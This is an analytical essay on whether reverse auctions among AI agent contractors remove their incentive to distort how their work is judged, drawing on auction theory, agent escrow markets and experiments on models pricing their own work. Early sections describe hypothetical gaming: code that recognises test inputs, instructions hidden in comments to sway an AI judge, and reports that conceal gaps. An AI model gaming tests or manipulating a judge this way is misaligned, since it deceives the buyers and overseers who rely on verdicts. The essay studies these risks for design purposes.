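# Competitive procurement as a way to remove AI contractors' stake in outcomes

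## What does it mean for an AI contractor to have a stake?

In competitive procurement, a buyer invites several suppliers to bid for work and hires the one that makes the best offer. Governments buy roads this way, and firms buy components. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and companies began planning, and in some cases building, markets where the suppliers are AI agents, programs that use large language models to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Bidding should keep the price down. It might also make the supplier indifferent to how the buyer judges the work, so that it has no reason to cheat.

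For example, a software firm might need a faulty payment module repaired. It posts a description of the fault, and three AI agents each name a price. The firm rejects any bidder without the required skills or track record and hires the cheapest of the rest. When the winner submits its code some hours later, the firm must check whether it is good enough. The firm may use a test suite, a set of automatic checks that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers, or an AI judge, another language model that reads the code and passes or fails it.

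The winning agent can repair the module. It can also write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or hide an instruction in the comments telling the AI judge to approve. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents, lists attacks on AI judges among the threats to agent markets, under the name "verification subversion".

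The case for competition as a cure runs in four steps:

1. A contractor distorts an evaluation because it gains from a good verdict.
2. What it gains is its surplus, the amount by which its payment exceeds its costs.
3. Competition between bidders removes surplus, since anyone who asks for much more than the job costs will lose to someone who asks for less.
4. Competition therefore removes the motive to distort.

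The second step assumes that the profit a contractor expects when it bids is the same as the amount of money that depends on the verdict once the work is done. If the two can differ, an auction may eliminate the expected profit while a lot of money still depends on the verdict. The other premises are also open to doubt, since competition may leave some surplus and an agent may want to pass for non-financial reasons. But if the second step fails, the conclusion fails too, even in a perfectly competitive market and even for a contractor that cares only about its pay.

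### The terms

The **buyer** is the person, firm or AI agent that delegates the task and pays for it. Economists call the buyer the principal. The **contractor** is the AI agent that bids for the task and does it. The term also covers the agent's owner, because the owner collects the money and decides how to train and instruct the agent. The **evaluator** judges the finished work, and may be the buyer, a third party or another AI. The evaluator's judgement is the **verdict**, and payment or future work may depend on it.

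Buyers make payment depend on the verdict because of **moral hazard**, the problem that a buyer cannot see how carefully the contractor works. An agent on a fixed fee can skip the difficult cases, hand in something that looks finished and save the computing time. **Contingent payment**, which the buyer makes only if the verdict is good, gives the contractor a reason to take care, but also a reason to get a good verdict by other means. **Distortion** is any action that improves the verdict without improving the work, such as recognising the test inputs or writing a persuasive report that hides a gap in the code. Repairing the module is not distortion, even if the contractor does it purely for the money.

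Two quantities carry most of the argument:

- **Surplus** (or rent) = expected payment − expected cost, reckoned when the contractor bids.
- **Stake in the verdict** = what the contractor gets from a good verdict − what it gets from a bad one, reckoned when the evaluator gives the verdict.

Surplus and stake are easy to confuse because either could be described as "what the contractor stands to gain". Surplus is the contractor's average gain across all possible outcomes, minus the cost of the work. The stake is the difference between its gains in two outcomes, measured after it has done the work. The definitions don't require the two amounts to be equal.

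An **outside interest** is anything besides pay that the contractor gains from winning the contract or from the outcome. An owner might bid below cost to give its agent access to valuable data in the buyer's systems. An agent might also have acquired a tendency in training to seek passing marks, regardless of who pays or how little.

Some round numbers help to distinguish these. Suppose that a task costs the contractor 60, mostly for computing time, and that the buyer pays only for work that passes evaluation. Suppose also that honest work passes with probability 0.8. It can fail because a test is faulty, the buyer's description is ambiguous, or an AI judge misreads a correct solution. To break even on average, the contractor must charge 60 / 0.8 = 75. Once it has submitted the work, it is therefore 75 better off with a pass than with a fail. The four-step argument works only if that difference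 is close to zero.

### Reverse auctions

In a reverse auction, sellers compete instead of buyers, and the lowest bid wins rather than the highest. The two standard forms are the first-price auction, in which the winner is paid its own bid, and the second-price auction, in which it is paid the lowest losing bid.

We ignore the verdict for now and assume the buyer pays on delivery. Contractor A can do the task for 60, B for 70 and C for 85, and each knows only its own cost.

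In a second-price auction, each contractor does best to bid exactly its cost. A, whose cost is 60, bids 60, wins, and receives B's bid of 70, for a surplus of 10. A higher bid would not have raised A's pay, because B's bid sets it, and a bid above 70 would have lost A the job. A bid below 60 would change the result only by undercutting a rival who had also bid below 60, and A would then be paid less than the job costs.

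In the first-price form, if A bid its cost of 60, it would win the job but make no profit. So A bids above its cost, and has to guess how high it can go and still win. If it expects the lowest rival bid to be a little over 70, it might bid 68, win the job and make a profit of 8. If it had bid 75, B could have won with a bid of 73.

A's surplus depends on how close its nearest rival's cost is to its own. If B's cost were 61, A would keep only 1 in the second-price auction. The claim that competition removes surplus rests on this intuition, though how far it holds depends on the number of bidders and how much their costs differ. AI agents could turn out to be unusually close rivals, because bidders that run on the same model would probably have much the same costs. Tomašev and colleagues worry, for other reasons, that agent markets will come to depend on a few underlying models.

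### Where the idea comes from

The four steps are a reconstruction, and no single author presents all of them. The closest works supply parts of the argument, some of which are hard to reconcile with the rest.

Bidding between programs is the oldest part. In the Contract Net Protocol, which dates from 1980, one program announces a task, others bid according to their capabilities, and the announcer picks the most suitable. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed running computing itself as a market, a system they called "agoric" after the Greek word for a marketplace. Processor time and storage space would have owners, who would charge the software objects (self-contained pieces of a program) that use them. Each object would pass its costs on to the objects it serves and could add a royalty to earn a profit. The user at the end of the chain would pay the whole bill.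 Miller and Drexler drew on economics, and Friedrich Hayek in particular, for the observation that prices in a working market tend to correspond to costs, which is roughly the claim that competition removes surplus.

But Miller and Drexler wanted to keep profit. Royalties were there to reward people for writing software that others could reuse. They also wanted prices to guide what software did, and much less to pressure it to do the work well. The goal, they wrote, was "not to make software sweat". An object can use the price of memory to calculate whether a computation is worth running, but that price does nothing to stop a program from passing off poor work as good. They acknowledged that trading has costs that work inside a single firm largely avoids, including the cost of establishing trust.

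The idea came back once language models could act as agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025) considered auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly in markets of AI agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026) is much closer to procurement. In it, Tomašev and colleagues doubt that a central registry of agents would scale and argue instead for decentralised hubs where a buyer advertises a task and agents or humans submit competing bids. The buyer checks the bidders' skills through digital certificates, may negotiate with them in plain language, and takes the most favourable bid, which need not be the cheapest.

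A smart contract, a blockchain program that carries out an agreement automatically, links the job's requirements to a way of checking them and to automatic penalties for breach. If a contractor defaults and the buyer auctions the task again, the contractor may have to cover the difference in price. The contractor also gets some protection, including compensation if the buyer cancels.

For the checking itself, Tomašev and colleagues offer several methods:

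- The buyer inspects the result directly, which suits code that comes with tests.
- A third party audits it: a specialised agent, a human expert or a panel.
- The contractor supplies a cryptographic proof that a particular program ran correctly on a particular input.
- Several agents judge the result, and those who side with the majority collect a reward.

Payment is held in escrow until the buyer or an authorised third party signs its approval. Where the work is hard to check, the contractor also puts down a deposit before starting. The work then counts as successful unless the buyer challenges it within a set period and puts down a matching deposit. If the two sides still disagree, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides what happens to the money.

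Tomašev and colleagues call this deposit a "financial stake" and expect it to keep the contractor to its agreement. It differs from the stake in the verdict but adds to it, since a contractor that forfeits its deposit after a bad verdict has more to lose from that verdict. In the four-step argument, by contrast, honesty is expected from a contractor with no stake in the verdict. Which expectation is sounder for a given task depends largely on whether it is easier to earn a good verdict or to fake one.

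They also don't treat price competition as a safeguard. They warn that agents in a competitive market may skip expensive safety checks to win on price or speed, and they want compulsory minimum checks for work such as financial transactions and handling health data.

### Escrow in operation

Parts of this system are already running. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for escrow contracts between agents on the Ethereum blockchain, and was still a draft in November 2026. The buyer names an evaluator when it creates the job, and locks the full price in the contract before work begins. After the contractor submits its work, only the evaluator can approve or reject it. The contractor receives the full price, less any fees, if the work is approved, and the buyer gets a full refund if the work is rejected or the deadline is missed. The standard has no partial payment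 and no appeal, so it is a nearly pure case of contingent payment.

Crapis and colleagues also show how to add bidding. Contractors sign their offers, the buyer picks one, and the contract checks that the winner signed that price. The winner receives what it bid, so this is a first-price auction. The buyer doesn't have to take the lowest offer, but it has a reason to because it pays the winning bid. They acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject as it likes.

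The evaluator can be an AI. In the online discussion of *ERC-8183*, one developer described a test in which three language models checked the same piece of work. Two confirmed it and one rejected it for insufficient evidence. The combined score of 0.667 fell below the threshold, so the work was rejected.

BNB Chain (2026), a separate blockchain network, announced on 18 May that a toolkit with its own version of this escrow system was live on its main network. According to the documentation, BNB Chain's *BNBAgent SDK*, the contractor can collect the money if the buyer raises no dispute within a set window after delivery. If the buyer does object, a group of approved voters can reject the work if enough of them vote to do so. A contractor may therefore be paid without persuading anybody, as long as the buyer notices nothing wrong before the window closes.

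Other companies have built marketplaces around escrow. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened one in beta on 30 June, with escrow for complex tasks, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026). NEAR AI (2026) built one with open bidding, and The Cryptonomist's *NEAR AI agents power new decentralized marketplace for autonomous economic transactions* (2026) reported its launch in early February. Under the rules in NEAR AI's *Agent Market Skill*, a guide for participating agents, each bidder submits a price, a delivery time and a short proposal. The money moves into escrow when the buyer chooses a bid and is released when the buyer accepts the work. If the buyer has not reviewed the work within 24 hours, the system automatically opens a dispute.

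In one job on NEAR AI's market, a buyer offered 10 NEAR, the network's own currency, for a written report that cited real sources. Three agents bid 10, 7 and 5.5 NEAR. The buyer hired the agent that bid 7 and passed over the lowest bidder, which wanted twelve hours where the others wanted one. The agent delivered the report, but the buyer did not review it within 24 hours, so a dispute began automatically. Nine days later, the ruling favored the buyer. The contractor had already spent whatever the report cost to produce, while its 7 NEAR payment still depended on the ruling.

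## How much surplus does a competitive auction leave the winner?

In the second-price auction, contractor A kept the difference between its own cost and B's. With any number of bidders, the winner's pay equals the second-lowest cost, so its surplus is the gap between the two lowest costs. We assume for now that the buyer still pays on delivery, whatever the verdict.

### The gap between the two lowest costs

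Suppose that each contractor's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 70, independently of the others, and that each contractor knows only its own. The costs are then like points scattered at random on a line 20 units long. With n bidders, the points cut the line into n + 1 pieces, which are equally long on average. The lowest cost lies one piece above 50, the second-lowest lies two pieces above, and the winner's surplus is the piece between them. For costs spread evenly over an interval of width w:

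expected surplus = w / (n + 1)

| Bidders | Winner's expected cost | Expected price | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.7 | 63.3 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 54 | 58 | 4 |
| 9 | 52 | 54 | 2 |
| 19 | 51 | 52 | 1 |

Each additional bidder reduces the winner's surplus by less than the one before. Going from four bidders to nineteen cuts the surplus by 3, but the buyer would need 39 bidders to bring it down to 0.5, and no finite number brings it to zero.

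The spread of costs matters just as much as the number of bidders. If all costs lay between 59 and 61, the winner of a two-bidder auction would keep a surplus of only about 0.67, which is less than the winner keeps with nineteen bidders when costs range from 50 to 70.

A simulation with AI models shows the effect of spread with the number of bidders fixed. In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) used the recorded scores of 110 language models on over 30,000 prompts to compute how the models' owners would bid for the right to answer each prompt. The highest bidder wins, pays its bid and collects a reward for a good answer, so its surplus is the expected reward minus its running costs and its bid.

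With four similar chat models, the winner kept 12.3% of that value on average. It kept 19.8% with four models that were good at different things, and 29.1% with one strong model among three weak ones. Bidders differed mainly in how likely they were to answer correctly, since running costs were small. But a contractor that is better than its rivals can demand more, just as a cheaper one can.

Costs need not be evenly spread, and there is a formula for the general case. Let F(c) be the probability that a contractor's cost is c or less, and f(c) the density, which measures how thickly costs cluster around c. A given cost x lies in the gap between the two lowest costs if exactly one contractor has a cost below x. The probability of that is n F(x) [1 − F(x)]^(n−1), and adding it up over all x gives the expected length of the gap. The winner's own cost has density n f(x) [1 − F(x)]^(n−1), which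 is the same expression with f in place of F. Hence:

expected surplus = E[F(c) / f(c)], where c is the winner's cost

*Essays on Asymmetric Information in Government Contracting* (West, 1992) derives the same formula for a first-price auction. If costs are spread evenly between 50 and 70, F(c)/f(c) is c − 50. With four bidders, the winner's expected cost is 54, so its expected surplus is 4, as before.

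The formula is more useful when cheap contractors are rare. Suppose the density rises steadily from zero at 50 to its peak at 70. With four bidders, the winner's surplus is then about 4.1, hardly more than before, but with nineteen it is about 2, twice as much as before. A market might look like this if only a few agents had found a cheap way to do the job.

### Changing the auction form

In a first-price auction with n bidders whose costs are evenly spread between 50 and 70, the equilibrium bid for a contractor with cost c is c + (70 − c)/n. A contractor with a cost of 54 and three rivals therefore bids 58. In effect, it assumes that it has the lowest cost and bids what it expects the next-lowest cost to be. The average price with four bidders is also 58, the same as in the second-price auction, although the two prices will usually differ on any given job.

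This is an instance of revenue equivalence, which Klemperer (2004), in *A Survey of Auction Theory*, calls the most fundamental result in the field. Any two auctions have the same expected price if both give the job to the contractor with the lowest cost and both leave nothing to a contractor with the highest possible cost. The result needs several conditions:

- The number of bidders is fixed, and they do not collude.
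- Each knows its own cost, and the costs are independent and follow the same distribution.
- Bidders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average profit.

The reason is that a contractor with a cost of 59 can always bid as if its cost were 60. It would then win as often as a contractor with a cost of 60 and make 1 more each time. Any auction has to leave it at least that much more than the contractor with a cost of 60, or it would do better to pretend. Adding up these steps from 70 down to the contractor's true cost gives its expected profit, which depends only on how often each type of contractor wins. Two auctions that pick the same winners therefore leave the same surplus. Economists call this surplus an **information rent**, because the contractor keeps it only as long as the buyer doesn't know its cost.

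When the conditions fail, the form of the auction matters. Risk-averse contractors in a first-price auction bid closer to their costs to avoid losing the job, which lowers the price. A contractor known to be much stronger than the rest may ask for too much and lose to a weaker one. Trivedi and colleagues deliberately looked for a bad equilibrium in their simulations, but the market with one strong model and three weak ones still lost only 5.1% of the achievable value in this way. With two strong models and two weak ones, the loss was 0.8%.

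### Reserve prices

A buyer can reduce the surplus further by refusing to pay more than a set amount, the reserve price. In 1981, Roger Myerson worked out which auction is best for the side that runs it. McAfee and McMillan, in *Government procurement and international trade*, apply his result to public contracts. They point out that a government that knew each firm's costs could order from the cheapest without holding a tender.

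Myerson's method replaces each contractor's cost with a **virtual cost**:

virtual cost = c + F(c) / f(c)

For costs evenly spread between 50 and 70, a contractor with cost c has a virtual cost of c + (c − 50), or 2c − 50. The second term is the extra rent the buyer has to pay cheaper contractors if it is also willing to hire one with cost c. The buyer should hire a contractor only if its virtual cost is no more than the task is worth. If the task is worth 80, solving 2c − 50 = 80 gives a reserve price of 65, regardless of the number of bidders.

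The logic is easiest to see with a single contractor. The buyer must offer 70 to be certain of a deal, which leaves it a gain of 10. If it offers 65, the contractor accepts with probability 0.75 and the buyer gains 15, for an average of 11.25. Offering 66 would be slightly worse than 65. The chance of a deal would rise by 5 percentage points, and each extra deal would be worth 14, adding 0.7 on average. But the buyer would also pay 1 more in the 75% of cases where the contractor would have accepted 65, losing 0.75 on average.

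Under this policy, the task goes undone a quarter of the time, even though it is worth 80 and the contractor would have done it for 70 or less. The contractor's expected surplus falls from 10 to about 5.6, while the buyer's rises by only 1.25, a combined loss of about 3.1. A second bidder would help the buyer far more: with two bidders and no reserve price, the buyer's expected surplus is 16.7. With four bidders, all the costs exceed 65 in only one of 256 auctions on average, and the reserve price raises the buyer's expected surplus by less than 0.01.

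The buyer also has to stick to its reserve price. If the lowest bid is 67, accepting it would still earn the buyer a profit of 13, and contractors that expect the buyer to give in will ignore the reserve price. Trivedi and colleagues describe a solution for platforms that have their own model. The platform enters its model in the auction and announces the value of the model's answer, which acts as a reserve price. If no contractor beats it, the platform's model does the job.

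Even the best auction leaves the winner a surplus if the contractors' costs are independent, but if the costs are correlated, the buyer can in theory take all of it.

### Correlated costs

Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, studied a seller whose bidders have information about each other that the seller lacks. They worked out exactly when the seller can earn as much as if it knew what every bidder would pay. The seller does this by attaching a suitable lottery to the auction, and a buyer can use the same method.

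For example, two contractors might each have a cost of either 50 or 70. Each contractor is equally likely to have either cost, and its rival has the same cost with probability 0.75. In a second-price auction, a contractor with a cost of 50 earns 20 if its rival's cost is 70 and nothing if its rival's cost is also 50, so it earns 5 on average. A contractor with a cost of 70 earns nothing in either case.

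The buyer now makes every bidder accept a side bet. A contractor pays the buyer 7.5 if its rival bids 50, and receives 2.5 if its rival bids 70.

- A contractor with a cost of 50 expects to lose 0.75 × 7.5 − 0.25 × 2.5 = 5 on the bet, which is exactly its surplus.
- A contractor with a cost of 70 expects to lose 0.25 × 7.5 − 0.75 × 2.5 = 0, so it is still willing to take part.

A contractor's bid doesn't affect its own bet, so its best strategy is still to bid its true cost. The cheaper contractor wins, and neither expects any profit.

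The scheme depends on **unlimited liability**, the assumption that the buyer can make a contractor pay however much it owes. A contractor with a cost of 70 that loses to a cheaper rival still owes 7.5. If both contractors have costs of 50, the winner receives just enough to cover the work and also owes 7.5. Danau and Vinella note that the standard full-extraction results apply when limited liability does not protect the agent.

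The bets also grow as the correlation weakens. If the rival's cost were the same with probability 0.51 instead of 0.75, each contractor would have to risk losing about 250 for a possible gain of about 240, on a job that costs at most 70.

Risk neutrality matters because a contractor with a cost of 70 breaks even only on average. If it disliked risk, it would stay away or demand extra pay. The buyer also has to know the probabilities, and the contractors must not learn too much about each other. Laohakunakorn notes that full extraction is possible for almost any pattern of correlation as long as bidders do not acquire information about each other first. In the example, a contractor that learned its rival's cost was 50 would refuse to bid, since it could only lose.

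AI agents built on the same few models may be less suited to this scheme than they seem. Trivedi and colleagues expect competing agents' values to move together, because a hard prompt is hard for all of them and their running costs are similar. Distillation, in which developers train a cheap model on a stronger one's output, also makes agents more alike. But Trivedi and colleagues conjecture that much of this common movement disappears once everyone can see the prompt.

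That would leave little correlation for the side bets to use. The scheme requires correlation in what the contractors know and the buyer doesn't. A publicly known rise in the price of computing time raises every contractor's cost but gives none of them private information. Two agents running on the same model, however, might both discover on reading the faulty payment module that the repair will take many attempts. Their private estimates would then be correlated, and the buyer could in principle use one agent's bid to set the other's bet. Conitzer and Lopomo discuss a version in which the correlation is with an outside signal instead, so a buyer might also use, for example, the running cost of similar jobs.

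In practice, a market would have to collect deposits from all bidders, including the losers, and estimate the correlation for each kind of task. Shared models are more likely to reduce surplus by narrowing the spread of costs. Identical copies with identical costs would leave the winner no surplus, so the buyer would not need a bet.

### Auctions for incentive contracts

In the auctions discussed so far, the winner's pay does not depend on how it does the work. Two models from the 1980s combine an auction with pay that depends on performance, and they give the most direct evidence on how competition affects both the winner's surplus and the link between its pay and its performance. In both models, performance means keeping costs down, which the buyer can measure from the accounts.

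The usual arrangement is a linear incentive contract. The contractor bids b, does the work at an actual cost of C, and receives b + s(C − b), where s is the share of any cost overrun that the buyer covers. The contract is fixed-price when s = 0, so the contractor bears the whole overrun, and cost-plus when s = 1, so the buyer covers it. For example, a contractor that bids 58 and spends 68 on computing receives 63 when s = 0.5.

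In *Bidding for Contracts* (McAfee and McMillan, 1986), the government sets one value of s for all bidders and takes sealed bids. A higher s reduces the contractor's risk and makes bidding more competitive, since a contractor with low costs gets less reimbursement and so keeps less of its advantage. With risk-neutral bidders, the winner's surplus is (1 − s) E[F(c)/f(c)], so s = 0.5 would cut the surplus from 4 to 2. But a higher s also gives the contractor less reason to save money. The best contract is usually somewhere between fixed-price and cost-plus, though it may be fixed-price and is never cost-plus.

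West, who builds on this model, predicts that the buyer should cover a smaller share of any overrun when there are more bidders or when their costs are closer together. Competition already reduces the winner's surplus in these cases, so the buyer can make the contractor bear more of the overrun. More of the winner's pay then depends on its performance.

Laffont and Tirole (1987), in *Auctioning Incentive Contracts*, let the contract vary with the bids. Each firm announces its expected cost, and the firm with the lowest wins. The winner receives a fixed payment and bears a share of any overrun. The fixed payment is higher when the winner's announced cost is lower or the second-lowest announced cost is higher. The winner also bears a larger share of overruns when its own announced cost is lower.

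A close rival therefore lowers the fixed payment but leaves the winner's share of overruns unchanged. More bidders tend to raise that share indirectly, because the winner is likely to have a lower cost and firms with lower costs bear more of any overrun.

A simple example using the earlier costs shows roughly how large the surplus is. Suppose the buyer only wants to pay as little as possible, and that saving an amount x on the job takes effort that the contractor values at x²/40 and that doesn't appear in any accounts. The best share for the winner to bear is then (70 − c)/20. With four bidders, this share averages 80% and the winner's expected surplus is about 2.7. With nineteen, the average share rises to 95% and the expected surplus falls to about 0.9.

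McAfee and McMillan (1987), in *Competition for Agency Contracts*, reach a similar answer for contractors whose pay depends on what they produce. A more able contractor receives a larger share of any extra output. The winner is usually more able when there are more bidders, so competition again tends to strengthen the link between pay and performance.

In the models from the 1980s, a standard auction can extract rent without changing the winner's incentives. *Competitive Procurement With Ex Post Moral Hazard* (Chakraborty, Khalil and Lawarree, 2021) calls this a "separation property" and traces it to assumptions such as risk neutrality and unlimited liability. The paper shows that with limited liability, extra bidders can leave the buyer worse off.

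What the contractors bid on also matters. In *Auctioning Incentive Contracts*, Onderstal (2004) compared ways for governments to hire firms that help unemployed people find work. In one, firms bid the reward they would accept for each unit of success, and the lowest bid wins. As the number of bidders grows, the reward shrinks and the winner's effort tends to zero. In another, the reward is fixed and firms bid a lump sum for the contract. The winner's effort then does not depend on the other bids, and the outcome approaches the best possible one as more firms take part. In his simulations, three bidders were enough to get within 5% of that outcome.

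Competition weakens performance pay in the first design, so the result of the 1980s models does not always hold. But the reward can fall towards zero only because a firm in Onderstal's model can take the contract and do nothing at no cost. The escrow markets for AI agents resemble the first design because the bid is the payment that depends on approval. However, an agent that has to spend 60 on computing before it submits anything cannot accept a payment close to zero.

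All these models assume that the buyer measures performance correctly. West drops that assumption and lets the contractor report its own costs, which the buyer can check only by paying for an audit. Suppose the buyer covers half of any overrun, and the job is equally likely to cost 10 more or 10 less than expected. A contractor whose costs came out low can claim they were high and collect an extra 10, so the chance to misreport is worth 5 on average. If an audit costs more than 5, the buyer never orders one.

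The bidders know this, and each lowers its bid until the buyer's expected total payment is 5 lower. The winner expects the same surplus as if cheating were impossible, and the buyer pays no more on average. Yet every contractor whose costs turn out low still falsifies its report, because the bidding is over by then and the false claim earns it another 10.

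## Do auctions among AI agents squeeze surplus in practice?

In theory, the winner of an auction keeps roughly the gap between its own cost and its closest rival's. This assumes that bidders know what a job will cost them and don't cooperate with each other. When several groups of researchers ran auctions among AI agents, competition reduced the winners' margins, but language models estimated their own costs and chances of success poorly. There is also some evidence that they can keep prices high without agreeing to do so.

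In many of these experiments, the agents buy tasks instead of selling their work. The highest bidder pays for the right to do a task and collects a reward at the end. The surplus is calculated the same way as when agents sell their work. If the reward is 100, an agent that pays 35 is in effect doing the work for 65, and if the work costs it 60, it keeps 5.

### Copies and close rivals

The surplus disappears if the two best bidders are identical. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, built a market with this property so that small programs could solve multi-step problems without a central controller. At each step, the programs bid to make the next move. The winner pays the second-highest bid, makes its move, and sells the new position to the winner of the next auction. A reward at the end of the task reaches earlier programs through the prices that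 later ones pay.

For each possible move, Chang and colleagues created at least two programs that could make it. These clones value a position equally, so in equilibrium they make the same bid. The winner then pays exactly what the position is worth to it and makes no profit.

Zero profit was a side effect of using clones. Without them, the seller received the highest bid while the buyer paid only the second-highest, so a program could bid far more than a position was worth to it without paying more. For example, if two programs valued a position at 1 and 2, it was an equilibrium for the first to bid 100 and the second to bid nothing. A clone of the second program would have had good reason to bid against the first.

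The effect of close rivals is clearest in the first-price version of the market. In one test, the programs had to move along a row of positions to a reward of 0.8 at the far end. With one program per move, the bids fell almost to zero because winners learned to pay as little as they could. With clones, the programs bid enough to pass the reward back along the row, but their bids were still further from the true values than in the best second-price version.

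These bidders were small neural networks, and one research team owned them all. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that the approach would fail with separate owners. An agent that expects no profit gains nothing by bidding, and because bidding carries some risk, it will probably stay out. Owners also wouldn't clone their agents, because the clones would compete away their profit.

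The first argument depends on what counts as a cost. Economists usually include whatever return an owner needs to make the business worthwhile, and a bidder with zero surplus by that measure has no reason to leave. But an owner also has to build its agent before it can bid, and if the price falls to the 60 that a job costs to run, nothing is left to pay for building it. The second argument is weaker in procurement, where several owners can rent the same model from the same developer. They would then compete with near-copies of their own agents without having cloned anything.

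Gemp and colleagues studied markets with some competition, but not between perfect copies. In their market, a language model does the work, and a small neural network, trained separately for each agent, sets the bids. The first test was an artificial translation task. Each agent could translate between one pair of languages, and a text might have to pass through several agents to earn a reward of $1. Translating French to English directly cost $0.50, but going through Spanish cost $0.02.

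The market collapsed when there was only one agent for each language pair. A sole buyer of the Spanish text could get it for almost nothing, so the agent that had translated the text into Spanish earned too little to cover its costs and went bankrupt. That left fewer buyers one step earlier in the chain, and the failures spread backward. The second-price auction avoided this only because the platform covered the difference between the two highest bids, which was $0.88 on one sale.

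Adding competitors solved the problem. Gemp and colleagues gave the agents for each language pair different costs, up to 50% above or below a base figure. With two agents per pair, two of the four bidding methods still did badly. One of these methods estimated the highest rival bid and bid randomly around that estimate, so it lost half its auctions even when the estimate was right. With four agents per pair, all four methods found profitable bids and kept the market working.

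If the bidders had behaved as the theory predicts, the winner's expected surplus would have been a third of the base cost with two rivals and a fifth with four. Gemp and colleagues conclude that more competition shrinks the agents' margins and raises the success rate, but they don't give the margin for each number of rivals.

They then tried the market on a research task called News Market. They generated 1,000 fictional corporate and scientific controversies and split each controversy's documents into four collections, one for each kind of publisher. To answer a question, the agents had to find a fact in one collection that led them to the next. Two agents competed to search each collection, using the same documents and underlying model but different search instructions. The alternative was a single agent that did all the searching.

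| Method | Success rate | Cost per task (US cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 48.4% | 0.035 |
| Single agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.8% | 1.060 |
| Market of Flash-Lite agents, simple bidding rule | 73.4% | 0.102 |
| Market of Flash-Lite agents, standard reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 0.053 |

The active agents in the 73.4% market made a profit, so different search instructions were enough to leave some surplus, even between agents with the same model and data. The market's advantage over a single agent nearly disappeared on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, where it scored 85.0% against 84.8% for a single Flash-Lite agent.

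The gap between the two News Market results came from how the agents learned to bid. Under the simple rule, an agent bid a little less after each win and a little more after each loss. The reinforcement learning method compared the profit from each sale with a running average of past profits. As competition pushed margins down, even profitable wins fell below that average, so the method penalized them and the agent learned to bid less. It then lost tasks it could have done at a profit.

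Trivedi and colleagues derive a limit on the winner's surplus in a first-price auction. They show that if the second-best bidder always values the task at 90% or more of the best bidder's average value, the winning bid in equilibrium is also at least 90% of that average. The winner's expected surplus is therefore at most 10% of the best bidder's average value. If a close rival is sometimes missing and the bidders know it, they bid lower and the limit no longer holds.

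The result also assumes that no agent bids more than the task is worth to it, so each agent needs a good idea of what the task is worth. Gemp and colleagues trained bidding networks rather than trusting their language models to work this out. In News Market, they also used a central model to score how useful each agent would be at each step, and this scoring made up almost half the market's running costs.

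### Can models price their own work?

If a buyer pays only for work that passes, a contractor has to forecast both its cost and the chance that its work will pass. With a cost of 60 and a 0.8 chance of passing, it needs to charge 75 to break even.

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether language models can make these forecasts. It used 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, each with tests that show whether a fix works. Before any attempt, six models read each bug's description and estimated their chance of fixing it in one attempt and the number of tokens they would use. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and developers charge by the token.

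| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success rate | Tokens forecast | Tokens used | Simulated auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
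| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

The six models succeeded about equally often but differed widely in how confident they were. Only the two Claude models forecast success better than predicting the average success rate for every task would have. All six underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of about 31. This may be partly because the models estimated the tokens needed for "one full solve attempt" from a description, but in the actual runs they could run tests and revise their work over many turns, which uses a lot of tokens.

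Fradkin and Krishnan then turned the forecasts into bids. Each simulated auction had one model and a random maximum price between $0 and $1. If the model bid below the maximum, it won and was paid the maximum, but it owed a $2 penalty if it failed the task. Its bid therefore depended heavily on its stated chance of success. At a stated chance of 92.9%, a model needs about 15 cents to cover the expected penalty. At 63.2%, it needs $1.16, which is above the $1 limit. This is why Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 only 5.4%, though both solved 80.6% of the tasks.

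Each model bid alone, so the 84.6% is not a win rate against other models. No model lost money overall. Gemini had the highest average profit, about 30 cents per task, while GPT-5.2 made less than one cent per task when perfect forecasts would have earned it about 39. But these profits depended on a maximum price that averaged 50 cents regardless of what the work cost. Profits would be much smaller against rivals bidding close to their own costs.

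To see how forecasting errors affect surplus in a competitive market, suppose three contractors each have a cost of 60 and a 0.8 chance of passing, and each bids the price at which it expects to break even. The first believes its chance is 0.93 and bids 64.5. The second estimates correctly and bids 75. The third believes its chance is 0.63 and bids 95. The first contractor wins. In a first-price auction, it receives 64.5 with probability 0.8, or 51.6 on average, so it loses an average of 8.4 per job. In a second-price auction, it receives the second contractor's bid of 75 when it passes, so it breaks even on average.

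Errors in estimating cost can do more damage. If a contractor expects to spend 12 on a job that will cost 60, it bids 15 and loses 48 on average. Overconfidence can also let a more expensive contractor win. One with a cost of 66 and the same overconfidence as the first contractor would bid 71 and beat the rival that had correctly bid 75.

More competition makes these losses more likely, because the lowest of many bids tends to come from a bidder that has underestimated the job. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse. Bidders can allow for it by asking for more, but only if they know how unreliable their estimates are. Until they learn this, competition can push their expected surplus below zero. According to the four-step argument for competition, a contractor with no surplus has no motive to distort the evaluation, but these contractors would be aiming for zero surplus and ending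 up below it.

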